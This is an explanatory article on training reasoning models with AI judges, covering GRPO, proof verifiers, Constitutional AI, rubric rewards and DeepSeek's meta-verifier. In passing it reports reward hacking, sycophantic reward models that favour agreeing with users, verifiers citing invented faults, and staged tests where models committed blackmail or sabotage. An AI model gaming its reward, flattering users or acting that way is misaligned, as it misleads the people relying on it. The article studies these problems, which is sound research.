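# Training Models to Reason Correctly with AI Feedback

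## What does it mean to train a model on an AI's judgement of its reasoning?

A language model can learn to reason better from another model's judgements. The first model writes solutions to problems, the second judges whether they are correct, and a training algorithm adjusts the first to write more solutions like those the second approved. Researchers have developed this method mostly in mathematics, where a solution is either sound or unsound and experts can usually tell which.

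The *generator* is the model being trained, which writes the solutions. The *verifier* is the model that reads and judges them. They can be separate models or one model given two different instructions. Some verifiers return only a score, while others also write a *critique*, which explains what is wrong in the solution and where. Either way, the training algorithm needs a number, called the *reward*, that represents how good each solution was.

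*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, presents the loop as a short algorithm. The generator writes a group of solutions to a problem (64 in DeepSeek's case), choosing words with some randomness so that the solutions differ. A scoring model gives each solution a reward. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the generator's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, to make the better-scoring solutions more probable and the worse-scoring ones less probable. The changed generator writes a new group, and the process repeats.

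During this loop, the generator improves by producing its own better attempts more often, without being given worked solutions. Its attempts must therefore differ in quality, and the scorer determines which ones count as better.

### The trouble with answer keys

For many problems, an AI judge seems unnecessary. If the answer is a known number, a simple program can compare it with the generator's answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the generator's answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. This is an *answer-key reward*, the usual kind in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It takes little compute, and the generator can't raise it by writing confident prose, but it checks only the final answer and not the reasoning before it.

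Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 below. The answer is right, but the method is wrong, because on 36/64 it gives 3/4 instead of 9/16. The pupil would get full marks if the teacher only checked the answer against a key, but none if the teacher read the working.

Language models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, though how often depends on the model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which final answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than the reasoning that led to them. In the paper's own tests, the gap was smaller for the best and largest models, although some earlier researchers thought the problem grew worse with size. On olympiad problems, *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found enough correct answers based on fallacious steps to conclude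 that grading by the answer alone "grossly" overestimates a model's reasoning. Two of the recurring faults were proof by example and trial and error, and both were more common on problems with a final answer.

So better models may need the teacher less, at least on problems of this type. But many problems in mathematics, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes, have no final answer to compare with an answer key.

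### From scores to an update

Much of the work in this field turns rewards into changes to the generator with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in the 2024 paper. The older standard method trains an extra model, often about as large as the generator, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the average of the group as the yardstick. For each solution it computes an *advantage*:

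advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take four solutions to one problem, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the good solution lies 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The squares of those distances are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times. They average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Dividing gives the good solution an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the bad ones about −0.58. (This is the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it, dividing by the size of the group. Software that divides by one less gets +1.5 and −0.5, which changes the size of the push and nothing else.)

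The algorithm then assigns each solution's advantage to every token in it, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Training makes those tokens more probable in their context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To keep the change small, the algorithm caps how much a single update can improve the training objective by shifting a token's probability, and it penalizes the generator for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

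Suppose the model makes four attempts to simplify 16/64. Attempt A cancels the 6s and gets 1/4, attempt B divides top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4, and attempts C and D get wrong answers. With an answer key, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1, so training reinforces the bogus cancellation as strongly as the valid division. If a verifier reads the working and catches the error in A, the rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0. Attempt B's advantage rises to +1.73, and attempt A's falls to −0.58, the same as for the wrong answers. If the verifier misses the error, the rewards are the same as with the answer key.

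Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to problems where nearly all the attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If 8 of 16 solutions earn a reward of 1, each of the eight has an advantage of +1. If only one does, its advantage is about +3.87. This is useful when that solution is actually correct, but less desirable when the verifier rewarded it by mistake. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training that round.

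### Is checking easier than writing?

The usual explanation for how a model can learn from a judge no more capable than itself is that judging a solution is easier than producing one. For example, someone who looks for the factors of 8051 by trying the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but anyone given the claim that 8051 = 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. The amount by which a model is better at judging solutions than at producing them is called its *generation-verification gap*, and the training loop depends on this gap.

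*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) classes this kind of gap as computational and traces it to the distinction between P and NP. Most computer scientists suspect that a fast way to check answers doesn't always imply a fast way to find them, but this is still unproven. The paper separates the computational gap from a factual one (recognising a name is easier than recalling it) and an aesthetic one (a reader can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him).

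Whether a model has a gap on a given task has to be measured. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap as the improvement in average quality from keeping or favouring the generator's solutions that the verifier rates highly. On trivia questions, the gap was under one percentage point for every model reported, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Four-by-four sudoku-type puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check, yet only the largest models gained anything. A model with 72 billion parameters got 8.8% of its attempts right, and filtering by its own verdicts added 17 points. Smaller models in the same family gained almost nothing, which suggests that a model may be unable to check solutions even when the task is easy to check in principle.

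Proofs are harder still to check. A factorisation can be checked completely with one mechanical operation, but checking a proof means following each inference. When the writer says that something "clearly follows", the reader has to prove the missing step. A proof may also be faulty because of what it leaves out. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution to an olympiad problem in which the generator asserted a general identity after establishing it at a single point. Human experts caught the gap, but a fairly strong verifier accepted the step.

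Researchers disagree somewhat about how much better models still are at checking reasoning than at producing it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wrote that this gap is lacking for proofs in ordinary language, and treated its absence as the obstacle to further progress. Pandit and colleagues are more hopeful. They had three leading models grade their own olympiad solutions step by step, and on most problems a model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a verifier that approved every step without reading would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were correct, making its two shares equal. Beating it shows that the models catch some errors, but is little evidence that they catch the errors that invalidate a proof.

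More recent evidence suggests that writing proofs and checking them are closely related skills. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on both, using 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Models that were better at writing proofs tended to be better at rejecting bad ones, with a rank correlation of 0.784 (1 would mean identical orderings). The correlation between writing and overall checking skill was only 0.214, partly because the best writer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also rejected many valid proofs over minor flaws. Eleven models is a small sample, but if spotting a false proof takes much of the ability needed to write a correct one, a model can't be relied on to check proofs much better than it writes them.

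Song and colleagues varied the generator and the verifier separately, and found that the gap widened with a more capable verifier and narrowed with a more capable generator, whose errors are harder to detect. Training that improves the generator therefore shrinks the gap, unless the verifier improves too.

### Learning from a verdict, or only using it

A verifier can also improve answers without training the generator. For example, the generator can write a hundred solutions, and the verifier can rank them so that the user sees only the top one. Or the verifier can critique a solution, and the generator can write a corrected version. Both methods improve the answers, sometimes a lot, but the generator's parameters don't change, so the whole process has to be repeated for the next problem. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao et al., 2025) distinguishes methods like these, which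 use more computation on each answer, from methods that update the model.

A less direct kind of training falls between the two, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists it separately. The verifier filters a large set of solutions, and the generator then trains on the ones that pass as though they were textbook examples. The verifier's judgements change the generator only by determining which solutions it trains on.

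Whether a verifier is used to train the generator or to select among its answers affects how to interpret a high score, which may reflect the generator alone or the generator and verifier together. It also affects the risk from a wrong judgement, which spoils one answer during selection but, during training, changes the model that writes all later answers.

### From word problems to proofs

This line of work began with using a trained model to select among solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) worked with versions of GPT-3, which could write fluent solutions to school arithmetic problems but often got them wrong. They collected 8,500 such problems in a dataset called GSM8K, which researchers went on to use for years. They briefly trained a generator on the problems, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem,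 and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a verifier to predict the label. On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. The improvement was about what they would have expected from a model 30 times larger.

They reasoned that verifying a solution is generally simpler than generating one. It is less certain what the verifier had learned. Its labels came from an answer key, so, as the researchers acknowledged, a solution that cancelled the 6s would have counted as correct. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, and suspected that it was relying on fairly coarse cues. Results improved as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to about 400, and then got worse, probably because a large enough set contains a few wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly ranks first.

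The next big advance came from training without a learned judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained with GRPO, sampling 16 solutions per question. Fixed rules determined the rewards. For mathematics, they checked mainly whether the final answer was right, and also whether the response followed the required format. The reward did not measure the quality of the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition whose answers are all numbers, the model's accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7% without changing the model. DeepSeek decided against using learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because, in its experience, large-scale training with them led to *reward hacking*, in which the generator learns to raise its score without doing the task any better.

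By the autumn of 2025, that success had brought the leading models close to full marks on AIME-type contests, and researchers turned to olympiads, where the marks are for the proof. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) argues that a reliable judge of proofs would let researchers repeat there the progress that answer keys had made possible on numerical problems. Human experts can mark a benchmark, but they can't mark every attempt in a training run. Formal proof checkers, which test proofs mechanically, need the proof in a special language. So in November 2025 DeepSeek published a proof generator that it had trained on a learned judge's scores, ten months after explaining why it avoided such judges.

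## How does this differ from using AI feedback to make a model harmless?

Anthropic used an AI judge to train a chatbot three years before DeepSeek trained a proof generator on a judge's scores. The aim was to improve which requests the chatbot refused, how it explained refusals, and how it treated the person asking. The training loop is much the same as the one for proofs, but this judge decides whether an answer is acceptable, which is a different kind of question from whether a proof is correct.

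### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label which answers were harmful. They replaced the labels with 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. Earlier training on human judgements had made their starting model helpful but not harmless.

In the first stage, this model criticised and rewrote its own answers. The researchers gave it prompts designed to draw out something harmful. One prompt, for example, asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then asked it to identify what was harmful or illegal in that answer, and its critique was that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. When they asked for a rewrite without the harmful content, the model advised against hacking the wifi. They ran four rounds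 of critique and rewriting on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote the rest. Finally, the researchers trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it stayed useful.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to a prompt, and a separate *feedback model* picks the better one under a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model assigned to each answer, say 70% for one and 30% for the other, because these graded labels worked much better than recording only the winner.

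The researchers then used the comparisons to train a *preference model*, which predicts which of two responses a judge would prefer. They kept human judges for helpfulness, so the training data combined 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The preference model's score became the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting chatbot hardly ever gave evasive answers, and crowdworkers found it less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities.

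### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison produces a winner, but the training algorithm needs a number for each answer. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

probability that the judge prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the rewards are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. It is about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the preference model until its rewards make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

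The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so the comparisons determine the rewards only up to an added constant, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Rewards of 3 and 2 fit the data exactly as well as −5 and −6, so no particular score marks the point where answers become acceptable. A verifier can instead learn from labels of "correct" and "incorrect". Liu and colleagues give the standard objective, which pushes the score towards 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. A score of 0.05 then means that the solution is probably wrong, whatever the other solutions look like.

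Suppose a generator makes two attempts to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and both proofs are wrong. In attempt A, it lists the primes below 100 and says that they show no sign of stopping. In attempt B, it multiplies the first few primes together, adds 1, and claims that the result is always a new prime. This works at first (2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31), but 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509.

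Most judges would say B is better. If they do so 88% of the time, the preference model learns to score B two points above A. A verifier that scores correctness gives both zero. Suppose these two attempts make up a whole group in GRPO. The correctness scores don't train the generator, because neither attempt beats the average. The preference scores produce advantages of +1 for B and −1 for A, so the generator learns to write a false proof more often. A much smaller gap would have the same effect, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards.

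That can still be useful. B is close to a valid proof (the new number needn't be prime, but none of its prime factors can be among the primes used to construct it), so a comparison can help a generator learn from a problem it can't yet solve. But this only helps if the judge preferred B because it was closer to correct. If B won because it reads more like a proof, the generator learns to imitate the style of a proof, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

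### How laboratories came to use it

Bai and colleagues had used AI comparisons only for harmlessness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023), tested whether AI comparisons could replace human ones more generally. The acronyms stand for reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the two answers affected the AI judge's choice, so they asked every question twice, swapping the answers the second time, and averaged the results.

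For summaries, the baseline was a model trained only on example summaries. Human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback to this baseline 71% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time. When evaluators compared the two feedback-trained models directly, they preferred each equally often. For harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% for a model trained on neither. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They also tried skipping the preference model and using the judge's rating of each answer, from 1 to 10, directly as the reward. Evaluators preferred this version's summaries 60% of the time over those from the usual method with a judge of the same size.

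More recent systems give the judge a detailed policy to apply. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI taught its reasoning models the text of its safety policies, then trained them with a reward model that was also given those policies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor method used for GPT-5. The reward is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the answer complies with the policy, multiplied by a score for how helpful it is. A very helpful answer that seriously violates the policy gets a reward of zero. A refusal can still get a good reward if it offers a useful alternative.

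Anthropic still trains with a constitution, but it has replaced the list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. When it published the new version in January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to write training data, including rankings of possible responses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such use. Claude drafted advice for people facing ethical dilemmas, then reread each draft alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. This is the earlier cycle of critique and revision, with a more capable model and a longer constitution. The researchers trained models on the results and tested them in staged situations that tempted them to commit blackmail or sabotage. The rate of misconduct was about 1% with the rewriting step and 19% without it.

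In an earlier attempt, the same team filtered examples of good behaviour using a language model prompted to look for the specific misconduct. This cut the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. Filtering by the preference model's score did worse. The team thinks this is because the preference model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in such situations.

### What makes the judgement right, and who can say so

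Whether a judgement about conduct is right depends on principles that somebody chose. Bai and colleagues say they picked their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and they rewrote some of them when the chatbot became too accusatory. They also changed the instructions to their human raters. Earlier raters had chosen the less harmful answer, which often meant rewarding an evasive one. The new raters were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless. The researchers believe this change is why they measured a much smaller gap between their helpful-only chatbot and the one also trained to be harmless. In mathematics, new marking instructions can change how much detail a proof has to include, but they can't change whether a mathematical claim, such as that 30,031 is prime, is true.

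As a result, disputes about harmlessness are harder to settle than disputes about proofs. Two mathematicians who disagree about a proof can go through it line by line until one of them finds a gap or gives way, and if that fails, they can try to write it out for a formal proof checker. Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. That can settle a dispute about what the company wants, but someone who thinks the constitution is wrong has no comparable procedure. A public vote might not help much either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people may endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", two statements the paper treats as equivalent.

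*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a reward based on a constitution depends on the choice of weights. The researchers had a model turn Claude's constitution into 329 criteria, and used a weighted sum of the scores on 89 of them as a reward. By raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones, they shifted three models' political answers to the right, even on topics absent from the training data. They say their method doesn't determine which priorities a model should have. A correctness score has no weights that set such priorities, although a marker does have to decide how severely to treat small omissions.

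Harmlessness training often compares answers with each other, but it doesn't have to, so relative versus absolute scoring does not sharply separate it from training for correct reasoning. Bai and colleagues trained a model to predict harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, and OpenAI's policy score is also absolute. Lee and colleagues had people rate each answer as harmless or not, because so many answers were equally safe that ranking them was difficult. The important difference for training is whether a score can show that every answer in a group fails, or that all of them are fine.

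### What the judge has to be able to do

The model that recommended the wifi app could explain why it shouldn't have as soon as the researchers asked, so it had the knowledge but wasn't applying it. This is probably why AI feedback on conduct worked with fairly weak judges. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with preference models trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues got clear improvements from a judge no larger than the model being trained.

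Checking proofs differs from checking for harm because a model that writes a false step often lacks the understanding needed to spot it. Liu and colleagues find the same link between solving and judging in existing studies of mathematics and coding.

Critiques of reasoning also have to be more accurate than critiques of harmfulness. Bai and colleagues found that many of their model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. With large models, asking directly for a rewrite, without a critique, worked about as well. A vague complaint is enough to make an answer milder, but a model told that step 4 of a proof is wrong, when the error is in step 7, is likely to damage a correct step and keep the wrong one.

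Some judgements about conduct need an expert. One criterion in OpenAI's policy is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Judging that for an answer about virology requires knowing some virology.

### What a biased judge does

An AI judge is more consistent than a crowd of human raters, so its mistakes are less likely to cancel out. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias", the reverse of how people often describe human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that AI feedback replaces the probability that a person would prefer an answer with the probability that an AI would, and that any bias in the substitute can distort what the model learns.

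Gaebler and colleagues tested how much of a gender bias in preference labels carries over into the reward. Ordinary reward models reproduced most of the bias, while rewards made up of separately scored criteria reproduced substantially less. A model trained with a biased judge ends up with skewed values or manners. Developers may never notice if they test the model with the same judge, or with people who share its bias.

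If a proof verifier tends to overlook unproved generalisations, the generator learns to write them. This can be just as hard to detect from inside the training run as a bias in harmlessness feedback, but an independent expert can still show that a particular proof fails.

### Answers that must be both accurate and careful

Medical advice doesn't fit neatly into either category, because an answer has to be both factually correct and suitably cautious, and how much caution is suitable is partly a matter of choice. Training for caution alone can make answers less accurate. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* cites findings from 2024 that basic AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct.

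Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to handle both in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each question, a language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items, and each item carries a weight: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 if it concerns a pitfall to avoid. A judge model decides whether the answer satisfies each item, and then

reward = total weight of the items satisfied ÷ total weight of all items

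An answer-key reward is a special case with one item, "the final answer matches". The researchers describe their method as a middle ground between preference rankings and rewards that a program can check.

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. A short rubric might include warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (essential), suggesting that the person talk to a doctor or pharmacist (important), using plain language (optional), and not telling the person to stop taking warfarin (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. A friendly answer that omits only the bleeding warning gets 1.9 ÷ 2.9, or about 0.66. A blunt, technical answer that gives the warning and avoids the pitfall, but misses the other two items, gets the same score. In a weighted sum, points for plain language and suggesting a doctor can make up for the missing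 warning. Multiplying separate scores for accuracy and care, as OpenAI does with helpfulness and safety, would prevent this, since a zero for either would make the reward zero.

Gunjal and colleagues also found fixed weights brittle. Their best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that physicians wrote rubrics for. Comparing the scores separates the effect of the rubric from that of a reference answer, which is a good answer that the judge or the model writing the rubric could consult.

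| How the judge marked answers in training | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall mark guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a rubric or a reference answer added about eight points, and giving it both added twelve. Rubrics written by people gave a similar 34.8%. HealthBench uses rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the rubric-trained models also did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than models trained on a plain mark out of ten.

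Rubrics are also useful where answer keys exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise unsound steps an answer key would miss. It also reports work in which using answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones gave better results than using either alone.

Accuracy and safety sometimes conflict. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the current, wiring and battery needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's earlier model o3 worked out the figures, while GPT-5 declined to give them and pointed to the safety standards for professional displays. If the person asking means harm, correct figures are worse than wrong ones, so a correctness score would reward the answer that the safety policy is meant to prevent.

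The distinction between correctness and conduct therefore applies to the separate things a judge looks for, and a single answer can involve both.

### Agreeable and polished answers

Both kinds of training use judge models, can use written critiques, and are open to reward hacking. When Bai and colleagues trained their chatbot for too long, it began adding stock reassurances to its replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that human, AI and program-checked rewards share the same underlying problem. Each compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one might get the same score.

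Preference models are especially easily misled by style. *RM-Bench* (2024) measures this with correct and incorrect answers to questions on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each answer comes in three versions of increasing length and formatting, and in the hardest pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). Among nearly 40 reward models, even the leading ones struggled to do better than chance on these pairs.

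Feedback can also favour agreeing with the user over telling the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake over one that corrected it. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples, they strengthened the reward model's existing tendency, making agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

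In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta found that human raters have only a weak preference for flattery. For each of three large sets of human comparisons, they subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which raters preferred the more agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right. The exceptions varied by dataset. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for another dataset leaned slightly against it.

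The same team then looked at AI judges. They picked out values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, and trained a small model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed them. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the effect seems to depend more on the rubric's content than on the use of an AI judge.

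## How is a model trained to check a proof?

Most language models will grade a proof if asked, but Shao and colleagues found that models trained with answer keys often passed faulty proofs, even ones with obvious gaps. Training a better verifier requires a set of marked proofs and a reward for agreeing with the marks. Experts take a long time to mark proofs, and a verifier can earn the reward without finding the expert's reason for the mark.

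### Earlier critics

OpenAI's early critique models learned by imitating people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. In one example, the summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the story is actually set in a video game. People wrote critiques like this one to train the model. They also judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict those judgements. People found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques. However, the researchers suspected that even large models could often tell an answer was bad without being able to explain why.

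*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that reviews computer code. Rating code reviews is difficult, because a rater who hasn't spotted a bug can't tell which reviews missed it. So contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They then ranked several reviews of the altered code, and a preference model turned the rankings into a reward for training the critic. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. The researchers think this is because raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to look for.

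On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time, but the critic also reported more imaginary bugs than people did. Critics that caught more real bugs tended to report more imaginary ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance between the two would be best for training.

CriticGPT wrote critiques for human readers, and the 2021 GSM8K verifier produced only a number. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini et al., 2024) had the verifier reason before scoring. The verifier checks the solution step by step, then answers "Is the answer correct?" Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". The paper averaged this score over 32 separate checks to reduce the effect of a mistake in any one of them.

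In one test problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The problem asks what percentage of her time she spent editing. One incorrect solution divides 90 by the total of 7.5 hours, without converting the minutes to hours, and answers 12%. A verifier that only outputs a number gave this solution a score of 0.84. The verifier that reasoned first calculated 1.5 ÷ 7.5 = 20% and gave the solution 0.25.

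To teach the verifier to reason like this, the researchers had another model write example checks and kept those that reached the right verdict. A guess would pass this filter half the time, so they also showed that model a correct solution while it wrote. The reasoning verifier and the number-only verifier were both trained only on school arithmetic. When picking the best of many solutions, the reasoning verifier beat the number-only one by 0.5 percentage points on elementary mathematics and 3.5 on abstract algebra. A version that answered yes or no without reasoning did about as well as the number-only one, so the gain seems to come from the written check.

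### DeepSeek's verifier

The verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2 also writes before it scores, but it judges whole proofs and is trained with reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that ask for a proof. The proofs came from an existing DeepSeek model that hadn't been trained to write them. Its drafts were short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds.

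Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or a severe gap. A proof that cited a result from a paper without proving it couldn't get 1.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and writes an analysis consisting of a critique and a score. If the analysis is in the required format, then

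reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

If the experts scored a proof 0, an analysis that also scores it 0 gets the full reward, one that scores it 0.5 gets half, and one that scores it 1 gets nothing. The verifier trains on this reward with GRPO.

This reward depends only on the score, not on the critique. Suppose an expert gives 0.5 to the earlier false proof that multiplying the first few primes and adding 1 always gives a new prime, because the idea is sound and the error is easy to repair. One analysis contains the correct objection that 30,031 is not prime, while another contains the false objection that 31 is divisible by 7. If both score the proof 0.5, both earn the full reward. If every analysis in the group gives that score, all the advantages are zero and training does nothing to discourage the false objection.

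The loophole exists only for flawed proofs, since a judge loses reward for marking down a perfect proof over an invented fault. But right verdicts with wrong or incomplete reasons are common. Kong and colleagues tested eleven models on faulty proofs, first counting any rejection as correct and then requiring the reasons to match an expert's. The stricter test lowered the average success rate by 12.3 percentage points. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* reports similar evidence. Training judges with reinforcement learning improved their results on proofs but not their precision on problems with final answers, and the paper concludes that current models often reward style or procedure rather than valid mathematics.

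If a verifier scores a proof correctly but describes a fault that isn't there, the mistake may not matter much unless a generator uses the critique to repair its proof. But a verifier that has learned to guess the score from how a proof looks will probably miss an error in a proof that looks good.

Shao and colleagues' remedy was a *meta-verifier*, a model that judges whether the faults a verifier reports are real and justify its score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these grades, in the same way that the verifier had learned to predict proof scores. The verifier then trained further with a new reward:

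reward = (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × meta-verifier's grade

If the meta-verifier gives 0 to the analysis with the false claim about 31, that analysis now earns 1 × 0 = 0, while the analysis that found the real error still earns 1. Because the two terms are multiplied, an analysis needs both an accurate score and a sound critique to earn a high reward.

On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The starting average of 0.85 suggests that most analyses were already reasonable. The meta-verifier assigned these grades, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them, so grades from experts would be better evidence of improvement.

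The meta-verifier can make mistakes too. Instead of adding another model to check it, Shao and colleagues rely on the idea that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. Testing the claim that 31 is divisible by 7 takes one division, but finding the real error requires doubting the word "always" and looking for a counterexample. Saunders and colleagues made the same assumption earlier.

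### Labelling proofs without experts

As the generator improves, it makes subtler errors, and the verifier needs marked examples of them. Shao and colleagues' experts at first marked these new proofs with the help of several analyses by the verifier. Much of their work then consisted of checking whether the reported faults were real, which is the meta-verifier's job. So the researchers automated it:

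1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks. The analysis is valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the proof's label. If no analysis has found a valid fault, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

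Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Five analyses give the proof a score of 1, one gives it 0.5, and two give it 0. The meta-verifier checks each of the three critical analyses five times. It confirms the fault found by one of the 0-score analyses in four checks, and the fault found by the other in three. Both analyses therefore count as valid, which meets the threshold k, so the proof is labeled 0 even though most of the analyses gave it 1.

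If only two of the five checks had confirmed the second of those faults, just one valid analysis would have given the proof a 0, so the proof would have gone to an expert or been dropped. If the checks had rejected all three critical analyses, the label would have been 1. In every case, labelling this proof takes 8 analyses and 15 checks.

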